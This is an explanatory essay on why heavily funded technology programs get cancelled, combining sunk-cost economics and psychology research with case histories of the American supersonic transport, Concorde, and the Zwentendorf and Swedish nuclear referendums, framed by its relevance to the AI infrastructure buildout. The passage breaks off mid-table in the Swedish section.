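# Large technology programs cancelled after heavy investment

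## Sunk costs and why they are expected to protect a program

Governments and companies sometimes abandon large technology programs after spending years and billions of dollars on them. The United States Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in 1993. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was completed but never entered commercial service. Germany shut its last working reactors in 2023. These decisions run against the common expectation that money already spent protects a program and that past some point nobody will stop it. The expectation matters for the AI buildout, the construction since 2023 of data centers, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence. If it is correct, early spending largely determines whether the buildout continues.

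A nuclear industry executive was unusually candid about expecting sunk costs to protect a program, in remarks that the journalist Mark Dowie published in 1981. The executive said the trick was to start building new plants before the anti-nuclear movement knew about them. By the time protesters challenged the license, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and any sane person would find it absurd to stop. That confidence rests partly on sound arithmetic, but also on a common error of judgment and the politics that develop around public spending.

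### The arithmetic of stopping

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. The cost to complete is what a program still needs before it is finished. The standard economic rule is to finish a program if the result will be worth more than the cost to complete, and otherwise to stop, ignoring past costs and benefits. Heath (1995), a decision researcher at the University of Chicago, counts this among the most basic principles of economics.

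Suppose a program will be worth $6 billion when it opens. Its builders have spent $4 billion and need another $5 billion to finish it. At a total cost of $9 billion, the program is a bad investment. Finishing it is still the right choice, because the remaining $5 billion buys something worth $6 billion.

Suppose the total cost and the worth of the finished program stay the same, but the decision comes earlier, when the builders have spent 2 billion and need another 7. They should stop, because finishing would mean paying 7 billion for something worth 6.

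| Billions of dollars | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Worth when finished | 6 | 6 |
| Already spent | 4 | 2 |
| Cost to complete | 5 | 7 |
| Total bill | 9 | 9 |
| Gain or loss from finishing, counted from today | +1 | −1 |
| Lifetime loss if the builders finish | 3 | 3 |
| Lifetime loss if the builders stop | 4 | 2 |

If a program's total cost is T, its value when finished is V and the amount already spent is S, then the cost to complete is T − S, and finishing is worthwhile when S exceeds T − V. In the example, T − V is 3 billion, so finishing is worthwhile once the builders have spent more than 3 billion. Past spending therefore legitimately protects a program by lowering the cost to complete.

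But this protection depends on the estimated total cost. Suppose the builders of the first program had originally promised a total of 5 billion. After spending 4 billion, they should have needed only 1 billion more. When the estimate rose to 9 billion, the margin in favor of finishing shrank from 5 billion to 1 billion. If the estimate rises again to 11 billion, with spending still at 4 billion, the cost to complete is 7 billion and the program fails the test. Each billion added to the estimate cancels the protection gained by spending a billion, so if a program spends a billion a year while its estimate grows by a billion a year, its cost to complete never falls.

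The other terms can change too. A competitor's product or a fall in demand can reduce what the program will be worth when finished. If the owners can sell the site and equipment for 1.5 billion, that money was never sunk, and in the first example it makes stopping the better choice. Penalties for breaking contracts favor continuing.

### The pull of money already spent

People do not reliably ignore sunk costs. In November 1981, when the US Senate was reviewing funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Denton argued that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". This is a sunk-cost argument, a public claim that a program should continue because so much has already been spent on it. Denton's sentence gave no figure for the cost of finishing the canal. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, the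 psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985) concede that senators may have had other motives for backing the canal, but reasonably infer that the senators chose this argument because they expected it to persuade.

Arkes and Blumer tested whether past spending changes behavior, using real money in one experiment. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 were randomly charged the full $15, $2 less, or $7 less. All of them could then see the same plays at no further charge, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The samples were small (17 to 19 people per group after the researchers excluded six who had bought as couples), and the first-half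 difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

The questionnaire results were far more lopsided. Students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling such a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent. Another group read a version with no earlier spending on the plane, in which an employee proposed using the last $1 million of research money to develop it and the rival's better plane was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 agreed. Students told of the earlier spending also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 on a scale of 100 against 34.

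Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. Stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted, and spending more postpones that admission. They also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people weigh gains and losses. In that model, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, and a certain loss hurts more than its size warrants. Someone who has already lost a lot on a failing project therefore finds a further loss easy to bear and a chance of rescuing the project very attractive, while stopping makes the loss certain.

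When the story described the airline in the third person, so that students were judging somebody else's project, 37 of 58 wanted to finish it, a smaller majority than among students playing the president. A government that inherits a program may therefore be less swayed by sunk costs than the one that launched it. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion, since a second test of personal involvement found no difference. Training in economics gave no protection. About a third of the students in each of three groups, one of which had just studied sunk costs in class, chose the more expensive and less enjoyable of two ski trips they had supposedly paid for. The ski question is a shaky test, though, because half of the students who imagined winning the trips still picked the more expensive one.

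Later research supports the sunk-cost effect but also shows its limits. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 results from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation. The effect was similar in size for decisions to put more money into an unfinished project and decisions to use something already paid for. It faded with time after a purchase, as it had at the theater, but grew over a long series of project decisions. The paper also lists cases where the effect did not appear. Households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more, and most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

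They also report a dispute over whether many experiments confuse money already spent with closeness to completion. The radar plane example is open to this objection because the project was 90 percent finished as well as expensive. The distinction matters for large programs because one whose estimated cost keeps rising can have spent enormous sums and still be far from complete.

The most recent replications point to smaller effects. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, reran three of Arkes's later studies on avoiding waste with 659 online participants. Two of the effects replicated but were weaker than in the originals, and the third, about a tax program, did not. Another replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, shows that past losses can also discourage spending. In this problem, a theatergoer has lost either a $10 bill or a $10 ticket and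 must decide whether to buy a ticket at the door. Ninety percent chose to buy one after losing the cash and 77 percent after losing the ticket, presumably because the second group felt they were paying twice for one play. Heavy past spending can also help a program's opponents. People make the same mistake when they reject the first invented program above because its total cost of 9 billion exceeds its value of 6 billion, although only 5 billion remains to be paid.

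There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes research by Marius Guenzel on acquisitions by publicly held companies, which found that sunk costs affect whether firms later sell what they bought. The bias therefore probably influences company leaders too, but a modest bias in individual judgment gives little protection to a program that must survive elections, lawsuits and annual budgets.

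### How a program builds its own defenders

A program can gain political protection without anyone making a mistake. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes how a policy changes the interests and expectations of people who then defend or attack it, a process called policy feedback. One form of feedback involves what Pierson calls "spoils", the benefits that a program hands out and that recipients organize to keep. His example, taken from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, is the pensions for American Civil War veterans, who organized after the first increases and demanded more. In a large technology program, the spoils are contracts and jobs, and the organized beneficiaries are suppliers, unions and the towns around the site.

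A policy can also be protected by the commitments people make in response to it, such as learning particular skills, buying particular things and settling in particular places. These choices are hard to undo, and Pierson points out that they are sunk costs in their own right. American housing and transport policy after the Second World War drew massive private investment into the suburbs, and the location of those homes and workplaces then limited what later governments could do about energy or school desegregation. Reagan could not privatize public pensions in part because workers would have had to pay twice, once for their parents' retirement under the old system and once for their own under the new. Pierson considers infrastructure especially prone to this kind of lock-in. A power plant is a good example, because factories, households and town budgets come to depend on it.

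A cost overrun can make a program harder to cancel even as it weakens the economic case for finishing it. The overrun raises the cost to complete, but it is also income for the contractors, who then have more reason to fight cancellation.

A policy can also create opponents. The American business regulations of the early 1970s affected so many industries at once that firms formed and revived common lobbies against them, and later scholars have studied how policies undermine their own support. Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold to explain which harms provoke a response. Voters must notice the harm and be able to trace it to a government decision, and it helps if those affected can talk to one another, as homeowners beside a toxic dump can. Large technology sites tend to meet all of these conditions. Pierson's essay is a review, and he acknowledges that it mostly collects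 illustrations. Nobody had established how often policy feedback occurs or when.

A program is entrenched when it has become politically hard to stop, and entrenchment usually grows with time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that in self-reinforcing processes, leaving a path gets harder with every step along it. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same color, and the process repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. Accidents matter much more early in the process than late, when they have almost no effect. By this logic, opponents have their best chance of stopping a program at the beginning, which is what worried the nuclear executive.

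Veto points work against entrenchment. A veto point is a body or office that can stop a program on its own by refusing consent, such as a legislature that must vote the money every year, a regulator that must grant an operating license, or the voters in a binding referendum. A program's defenders have to win at every veto point each time the question comes up, and a single loss can end the program. If a program has a 90 percent chance of getting through each annual vote and the votes are independent, its chance of surviving ten of them is about 35 percent. Entrenchment raises the chance of passing each vote, and a program that needs no further consent once construction starts does not face this risk.

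### Three kinds of cancellation, and the need for survivors

How much protection a program should have depends on when the decision is made. Congress stopped the supersonic transport and the Super Collider while work was still under way, when finishing them would still have cost a lot and a rising estimate could change the decision. Shoreham was finished but never used. Almost nothing remained to be spent on completing it, so the decision depended on the costs and risks of running the plant against the value of its power. Closing a working plant is the hardest reversal to explain by money alone. Germany closed reactors that had run for decades. Their construction costs were long past, and their customers, staff and host towns had adapted to them, so both financial and political considerations should have favored keeping them open.

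Studying only cancelled programs would give a misleading explanation of why they were cancelled. Many large programs that went into service also had overruns, protests and broken promises, but a list made up only of failures would make any one of these look decisive. Pierson saw the same difficulty in studying lock-in, which often keeps an argument from ever happening, so an analyst can detect it only by comparison with a case where lock-in did not occur. Each cancellation therefore needs to be compared with a similar program that ran into similar trouble and went on, as Concorde did while its American rival was cancelled. Any two programs differ in several respects, so a condition that separates them in pair after pair, across countries and decades, is a much better candidate for a cause than a difference found in only one pair.

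## The American supersonic transport, 1961 to 1971

The American supersonic transport, or SST, was an airliner that would have flown faster than sound, and the federal government paid for it largely because Britain and France were already building one. Congress first funded it in 1961, giving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) $11 million. The next year the British and French merged their separate programs into a single aircraft, Concorde. On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways ordered six Concordes, and a day later President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better supersonic airliner.

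The US government had paid for military aircraft whose technology was later used in airliners, but it had never sponsored and directed a civilian aircraft, according to Bell's history thesis, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974). Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development cost and capped the government's share at $750 million. The manufacturers disliked risking $250 million on an aircraft that might never make a profit. In December 1963 two financial advisers, the former World Bank head Eugene Black and the industrialist Stanley Osborne, sided with them and recommended that the government pay 90 percent and recover the money through a royalty on each aircraft sold. President Johnson, who had taken office a month earlier, agreed.

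Kennedy had also told Congress that the program ought to stop if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft proved uneconomic, or if its sonic booms disturbed the public too much. Primack and von Hippel quote this part of his message in *The Supersonic Transport*.

### A wing that moved

Black and Osborne had warned against racing Concorde with a plane that was only slightly better. Johnson accepted that advice too, and in 1964 he committed the country to a larger and much faster aircraft. Concorde would carry 128 people at about 1,450 miles an hour. The American plane would carry nearly 300 at 1,800 miles an hour. At that speed, air friction makes the skin too hot for aluminum, so the builders would have to use titanium.

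Boeing won the airframe contract on December 31, 1966, with a design whose wings swung on pivots, extending straight out for the most lift at takeoff and sweeping sharply back for supersonic flight. Lockheed, the losing finalist, had proposed a fixed, roughly triangular wing. Evaluators from the government and the airlines thought Boeing's design would be quieter and more stable near airports and would burn less fuel if the plane had to fly below the speed of sound over land.

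The pivots would have had to carry the aircraft's whole weight in flight. They needed heavy bearings and a stronger structure around them, and the extra weight reduced the payload. The only American precedent was the F-111, a far smaller fighter-bomber. In February 1968 Boeing asked for a delay to make what it called improvements. By September it had nearly abandoned the swinging wing, and in January 1969 it submitted a fixed-wing design much like Lockheed's losing design. The plane now weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's objective. Heavier aircraft make louder booms, and the expected pressure of the boom in cruise had grown from 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot. Concorde made its first flight that March.

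Richard Nixon, the new president, ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials split into panels, whose reports were mostly unfavorable. The second review came from outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, who recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway in September 1969, saying that a supersonic transport was going to be built and that the only question was which country would build it. His staff refused to give Congress the Garwin report, which came out only in August 1971, after a lawsuit and after the program had been cancelled. Primack and von Hippel judge that by 1969 all three of Kennedy's grounds for stopping the program applied. That seems fair on the sonic booms and the economics. On the technical side, Boeing could probably have built a fixed-wing plane, but not one that was small, quiet and profitable.

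### Proxmire and his allies

Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, had opposed the program since 1963, when he tried to strike its first large appropriation. He thought that a government paying nearly all the cost would end up running the engineering and accounts of private companies, and he called that a step toward nationalizing them. His objection then was not environmental. He lost that year and kept losing for the rest of the decade, but the hearings he ran in 1970 gave better-informed critics a national platform.

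The sonic boom drew the first organized opposition. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave along its whole route, which people on the ground hear as an explosion across a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance by having military jets produce 1,254 booms over Oklahoma City in about five months. Residents filed 15,452 complaints and 4,901 damage claims, and only 73 percent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, well below what Boeing's final design would have produced.

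William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from his house in the evenings. He mailed newsletters to about 4,000 members, and newspapers printed his maps of the areas where regular flights would cause sonic booms. In April 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civilian supersonic flight over the United States. The FAA meant to calm opponents, but the ban would also eliminate the coast-to-coast routes on which the agency had based many of its sales estimates.

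The two sides also argued about noise around airports. Garwin, who testified against the plane after his own report had been suppressed, said one SST on the runway would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. That was correct for sound energy, but as the FAA's experts pointed out, 50 times the energy does not sound 50 times as loud. Karl Kryter, who had devised the noise scale, thought Garwin had overstated his case but that the plane would still be intolerably loud. Leo Beranek, a supporter of the plane who chaired the Department of Transportation's own committee on community noise, created a worse problem for Boeing when he said that quieting the engines properly would add nearly 50,000 pounds to the aircraft, about its entire payload.

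The argument over the upper atmosphere was the least settled. The SST would have cruised in the stratosphere, where the air mixes so slowly that exhaust can linger for one to three years. Russell Train, chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, told Proxmire's committee in May 1970 that 500 supersonic aircraft might in time raise the water vapor there by 50 to 100 percent. That could warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, later estimated 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research answered that the ozone loss amounted to what a person would experience by moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado. A study group convened by MIT also tended to discount the ozone danger but asked for better measurements.

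The most alarming forecast came from Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, who calculated that a fleet of 500 could halve the ozone in a year. Newspapers reported it at the end of May 1971, after the last vote, so it cannot explain the result. Supporters' inability to rule out the damage did matter in Congress. Senator William Spong of Virginia told Bell that where the evidence was inconclusive, he had decided to side with the environmentalists until somebody proved them wrong.

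It was also unclear who would buy the plane. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy had used, had found no economic justification for the program. Pan American reserved 15 of the aircraft and TWA six, at $100,000 per reservation, because they flew the ocean routes on which foreign airlines might use Concorde. Most other American carriers were lukewarm. They had only recently paid off their first jets, and by 1970 they could not afford all the jumbo jets Boeing wanted to sell them. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the issue inside the Department of Transportation, calculated that the SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as the Boeing 747. The government needed to sell 300 aircraft to get its money back.

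Moss also helped set up the Coalition Against the SST, which united the groups opposing the program. Two Senate aides worked with it to collect public statements against the SST from 15 prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left. When the Department of Transportation sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts his state could expect, the Princeton economist George Eads drew another map showing that all but a few states paid more in taxes than they got back.

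### The votes

Congress voted on the aircraft almost every year. The table leaves out voice votes and procedural ones.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For the aircraft | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | Cut the year's money from $280 million to $80 million | 58 | 31 |
| October 1967 | Senate | Cut $142 million to $1 million | 54 | 19 |
| December 1969 | Senate | Strike out all funds | 58 | 22 |
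| December 3, 1970 | Senate | Strike out all funds ($290 million) | 41 | 52 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | Strike out the remaining funds | 204 | 215 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | Restore the funds | 46 | 51 |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Resume development | 201 | 195 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Strike out the money for resuming | 37 | 58 |

Senate opposition to the supersonic transport grew from 22 votes to 52 in a single year. Newly elected senators had little to do with the change, because those elected in November 1970 had not yet taken their seats. Boeing was ready to build by then, so the annual funding request had tripled to nearly $290 million while the Vietnam War strained the budget. The first Earth Day, a nationwide teach-in on the environment, had taken place in April 1970, during the primary elections.

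The political bargaining that had protected the program also stopped working. Washington State's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, chaired powerful committees and could reward or punish colleagues. After the 1967 vote, Magnuson boasted that he could have won over half of Proxmire's 19 votes if he had needed them. One of his aides blamed the 1970 defeat on public attention, saying that vote trading works on matters nobody is watching.

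The December vote did not settle the SST's funding. The House had narrowly kept the money in, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate then filibustered the whole transportation budget, and on December 29 the Senate set the compromise aside, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). With the session about to expire, the two sides agreed to fund the SST through March 30 and then vote on it separately. This deal was bad for the SST, which had been part of a large bill that members had other reasons to pass and now needed a majority on its own in both chambers.

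In the House, Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois moved to delete the remaining $134 million, a figure from the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I*. The House had just changed its rules to allow votes on amendments to be recorded by name. Previously, tellers had only counted members as they filed past, so a member could support the plane and tell constituents otherwise. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* gives the result as 215 to 204. Other sources give about 217 to 203, probably because the House voted twice that day.

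Nixon lobbied the Senate hard. Time's *How the SST Died* describes a letter in which he told Margaret Chase Smith, a wavering Maine Republican, that he was rescinding an order to close a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters, said she was gratified, and voted no. Seventeen Republicans voted against him. Seven of the 11 new senators also voted against him, the same split as among their predecessors.

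Supporters tried again in May, when the House voted 201 to 195 to spend $85 million on development instead of on closing the program down (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*). Nixon congratulated the House in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* and warned that the country might lose the skills and experience of thousands of workers. His argument had merit, since a program that has lost its engineers costs more to complete. The Senate rejected the funding a week later, by a wider margin than in March.

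Figures for the program's cost range from $860 million to more than $1 billion, depending mostly on whether they include termination payments. The government had spent about $860 million on development by March 1971. In May the Senate voted 92 to 3 for termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the program, according to *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The payments came to roughly $155 million, bringing the total to just over $1 billion.

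### Why the money already spent did not save it

Supporters used the sunk-cost argument openly. Senator Milton Young of North Dakota said that two-thirds of the planned federal money had already been spent and that stopping would be, in Bell's paraphrase, "a waste of the more than $800 million already applied". Representative William Whitehurst of Virginia put the share at four-fifths. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate in economics, replied in the Senate hearings that if having wasted $800 million was a good reason to continue, having wasted $1.8 billion would be an even better one.

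The argument did persuade some people. Bell traced every member who changed sides and found that 31 in the House moved toward the plane and 32 moved away from it. In the Senate, one moved toward it and 19 moved away. Several of the new supporters said the government was in too deep to quit, but members' reasons are less certain than the counts, because only five of the 31 House converts sent Bell a usable answer. Among those who turned against the program, more named its cost than the environment, and some said they would not throw good money after bad. The same $800 million led some members to support the program and others to oppose it. Senator Len Jordan of Idaho, who remembered Kennedy's $750 million limit, saw it as evidence that the program could not be trusted.

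Supporters also had trouble saying how much work remained. Young's two-thirds referred to two prototypes. The Garwin report estimated that getting from prototypes to a production aircraft might take another $3 billion to $5 billion. By that estimate, the government had paid for between a seventh and a fifth of the job. In the last months, supporters told environmentalists that they were asking Congress only for two harmless prototypes, and told taxpayers that royalties on hundreds of sales would pay everything back. Bell points out that these promises conflicted, because nobody could count on the royalties if the prototypes were a test that the plane might fail.

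The program had also made few people dependent on it. Advocates predicted 150,000 or more jobs at full production, but a Boeing spokesman said in December 1970 that the SST accounted for only 4,800 in Seattle. No airline flew the plane and no town had grown up around it. Organized labor lobbied hard for the SST, but Hubert Humphrey voted against it even though he owed labor a great deal.

Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition would have won alone. His letters support this reasonably well, as does the way the two objections reinforced each other. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate and a supporter of the plane, told him that every concession to the environmentalists made the economics worse.

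### Concorde, the plane that went on

Concorde had most of the same problems. It was loud and over budget, its booms kept it from flying supersonically over most land, and it burned even more fuel per passenger. Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, told a congressional committee in 1970 that Britain would have dropped it years before on cost grounds. She said Britain stayed in because the international treaty was difficult to leave and cancelling would mean losing face and 60,000 jobs.

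The 1962 treaty between Britain and France was the main reason Concorde survived when the American supersonic transport did not. Harold Wilson's Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde when it took office in October 1964, but the treaty had no withdrawal clause, and the government's lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice for damages. Neither government could safely stop the project without the other's consent. The American program could be stopped at several points, and either chamber of Congress could end it by refusing one year's funding.

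Concorde was also much further along. Its builders had used mostly aluminum and known methods, and by March 1971 its prototypes had been flying for two years. Boeing hoped to fly its prototype in 1972. Some of this gap came from the choice of a swinging wing, which delayed the American program by about two years and pushed its biggest bills into 1970 and 1971, when Congress was least willing to pay them.

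Prestige is a less clear difference between the American program and Concorde, because it mattered to both. Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all said that American leadership in the air was at stake, and Charles de Gaulle saw Concorde as part of restoring French grandeur. But American manufacturers had built 84 percent of the non-communist world's airliners, and American astronauts had just walked on the moon. Cancelling one aircraft was therefore less humiliating for the United States than cancelling Concorde would have been for Britain or France.

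In the United States, Congress held hearings where Garwin, Train and Samuelson could contradict the administration under oath or close to it, and where members could demand documents, though they did not always get them. In Britain and France ministers decided, and a government with a majority in Parliament could expect to get its spending through. Openness helped the SST's opponents, but it would have achieved little without the annual vote. Goldring also argued against Concorde in public, but Britain had no equivalent of the Senate roll call for her to influence.

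Concorde survived, and the sunk-cost error is also known as the Concorde fallacy. In 1976 the biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle published a paper in *Nature* criticizing a theory that the parent who had invested less in its young so far would be more tempted to desert them. They objected that the choice should depend on future prospects. Dawkins named the mistake after the claim that too much had been spent on the airliner to scrap it. In 1980 he and Jane Brockmann asked whether digger wasps commit the same fallacy. When two wasps fought over a burrow, each seemed to fight according to how much prey she had brought in herself, regardless of how much the burrow held. The phrase later spread to economics and psychology.

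The name "Concorde fallacy" is slightly unfair. Britain surely had plenty of people who could not bear to waste the money already spent, but its treaty with France would have given it a reason to continue even without them. Withdrawing would have brought a lawsuit, which was a future cost. Clearer examples of the sunk-cost argument came from the American Congress, where supporters of the supersonic transport used it and lost.

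Even if Congress had not cancelled the SST, the airlines might well have rejected it. Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, and oil prices soared later that year, which would have made the fuel-hungry SST more expensive to fly. Only the two national airlines, Air France and British Airways, ever put Concorde into regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. An American plane that needed 300 sales to repay the government would very likely have failed.

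Concorde had almost no willing customers, yet it flew for 27 years. Airlines cannot stop a government from building a plane by refusing to buy it, and in 1971 the Treasury was paying 90 percent of the development cost. If Congress had not voted to end funding, Boeing would probably have finished the two prototypes. The airlines' refusal would then have become a problem at the production stage, when Nixon or his successor would have had to choose between abandoning a flying aircraft and asking for several billion dollars more, with a far larger sunk cost as an argument for continuing.

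## Nuclear power put to a vote in Austria, Sweden and Italy, 1978 to 1987

In 1978 Austrian voters rejected a nuclear plant that was complete and held all its permits, unlike the supersonic transport, which Congress cancelled before Boeing had finished a prototype. Sweden and Italy also held national votes on nuclear power over the next nine years. Swedes chose to finish and use every reactor they had begun. Italians repealed three fairly obscure legal provisions, and by 1990 their politicians had closed every reactor in the country.

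### Zwentendorf

In March 1971 the Austrian government under Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Socialist, decided to build a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometers west of Vienna. The conservative People's Party had begun the planning when it governed in the 1960s, and its governor in Lower Austria had fought to get the plant and its jobs for his state. The federal utility owned half of the plant and the utilities of seven states owned the other half, all of them publicly controlled. The government preferred the offer from the Swedish firm ASEA but chose a consortium that included Austrian companies, to show what those companies could do (Christian Forstner's chapter on Austria in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, 2020).

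Work on the plant began in April 1972 and took four years, according to *before the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, which gives its capacity as about 732 megawatts. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, or 1.02 billion euros, according to *after the referendum* on the same site. That figure includes years of upkeep and the cost of winding the project up, so less had been spent by the day of the vote.

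Few people objected at first. The earliest protesters were local doctors, conservationists and a public health league that had grown out of the eugenics movement. Maoist students joined in 1975, and by then the government also faced opposition to a second plant planned near Linz. In the fall of 1976 it responded by holding public debates between experts in ten cities. It expected better information to calm people, but opponents packed the halls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, based in Vienna, kept notes on the meetings and described the one in Salzburg as "a festival for professional demonstrators". Local groups had already formed a national organization, and the debates gave them press coverage across the country and a chance to rally supporters in each city.

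Kreisky's party held a majority in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, and could have passed a law to open the plant without asking the voters. But he wanted the People's Party to share the responsibility. In the summer of 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks, saying that his party favored nuclear power in principle but that the safety of Zwentendorf was unresolved. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a study of Austria's rejection of nuclear energy, concludes that Taus hoped to copy the Swedish opposition, which had won an election in 1976 partly on this issue. Kreisky had resisted calls for a referendum, but he now saw one as a way to avoid taking sole blame for a project both parties had started. A majority of the National Council can put a law to a popular vote, as Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains. Kreisky chose a referendum because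 he expected to win, and it gave voters a power to block the plant that they had not had before.

Polls had shown a clear majority in favor, but the lead shrank. A few days before the vote, Kreisky told reporters he would not say that he was certain to stay in office or that a defeat would not affect him. Forstner writes that Kreisky promised to resign, but the words Bayer quotes are more guarded. Most Austrians probably still took them as a threat to resign. Kreisky meant the threat to bring out Socialist voters, but it also gave People's Party supporters who favored nuclear power a reason to vote against it.

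On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.47 percent to 49.53. If about 15,000 no voters had voted yes, the plant would have opened. Turnout was 64 percent, compared with more than 91 percent in the national elections of that decade.

The opposition's part in the defeat is easier to see in the turnout than in the no vote. Forstner thinks some conservatives probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky, but the ballot was secret, so nobody can confirm this. Bayer cites an analysis showing that many people in strongly conservative towns and districts stayed at home. The People's Party had told its supporters to follow their consciences, so nobody mobilized the many who favored the plant. Forstner blames the Socialists for failing to bring out their own voters. Both explanations could be true, and the margin was only 30,000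 votes, so almost any group could have decided the result.

Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, may have decided Austria's 1978 referendum. It voted 84.4 percent against nuclear power, by a margin larger than the national one. Its people had marched for years against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border at Rüthi, with strong support from the main local newspaper. In 1964 about 20,000 of them had stopped a ship's christening because the federal government had chosen its name. Even Vorarlberg's Socialists campaigned for a no.

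The sunk-cost argument was prominent in the campaign. Heinz Stockinger, who had helped run one of the two national groups opposing the plant, recalled twenty years later that "We can't waste all that money!" had been the other side's strongest point. His account appears in *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, published by the Salzburg campaign group PLAGE. As an opponent, he may have exaggerated the strength of the argument he helped defeat, but it does fit the case, since almost nothing remained to be spent on construction. But starting the reactor would have made it radioactive, creating a waste problem that Austria had not solved and making the plant much more expensive to dismantle eventually.

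### How a narrow no became national policy

In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned the production of electricity from nuclear fission. No party wanted to fight the coming election over Zwentendorf, and the ban took the subject off the agenda. Kreisky stayed in office, disappointing anyone who had voted no to remove him, and in May 1979 he led his party to its best result since the war.

The ban could still be lifted, but the parties had agreed that this would take a two-thirds majority in parliament and a second referendum. The owners kept the plant in working order with a staff of 200 until 1985, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. Trade unions led a fairly successful petition in 1980 to open it, and polls in the early 1980s showed a majority turning in favor. On March 21, 1985, Chancellor Fred Sinowatz, Kreisky's Socialist successor, asked the National Council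 for a second referendum. His motion won 91 votes to 90, far short of two-thirds, because the People's Party voted against it as a bloc. Some of its members had publicly supported nuclear power for years, but an agreement would have looked like a Socialist victory.

The owners then began to wind up the project. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 ended the political argument too, and within days leading politicians of both big parties had declared Zwentendorf dead. Forstner dates Austria's final rejection to 1985, which is right for the plant, and Bayer dates it to 1986, which is right for nuclear power as a political question. Bayer also argues that party leaders, more than the protest movement, made opposition to nuclear power part of the national identity. His reading of the parliamentary debates supports this. The movement had largely dissolved after the referendum, while the parties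 first blocked a reversal and then embraced the ban.

After that, the policy gained defenders. A Green party entered parliament in November 1986, partly because of the campaigns against Zwentendorf and a hydroelectric dam, according to the House of Austrian History. A constitutional law of 1999 prohibits building nuclear plants or opening existing ones. In 2021 Chancellor Sebastian Kurz, whose People's Party had planned Zwentendorf, said nuclear power was neither sustainable nor safe, according to The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021). This is policy feedback in Pierson's sense, except that the policy was a refusal to use nuclear power. The title of Müller's *Austria*, a later study of the parties, describes this as a change from "party competition accident to state doctrine", which seems about right.

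### Sweden's distant deadline

Sweden had built much more by the time it voted in March 1980. Six reactors were producing roughly a quarter of its electricity, four more were finished or nearly finished, and another two were under construction. Olof Palme's Social Democrats had lost power in 1976 partly because they supported nuclear power, and the coalition that replaced them, under Thorbjörn Fälldin of the antinuclear Centre Party, fell apart over the issue two years later. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Palme agreed to a referendum, which kept the question out of that year's election.

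Parliament decided the wording, and the parties offered voters three options.

| Option | Main backers | Proposal | Share of vote |
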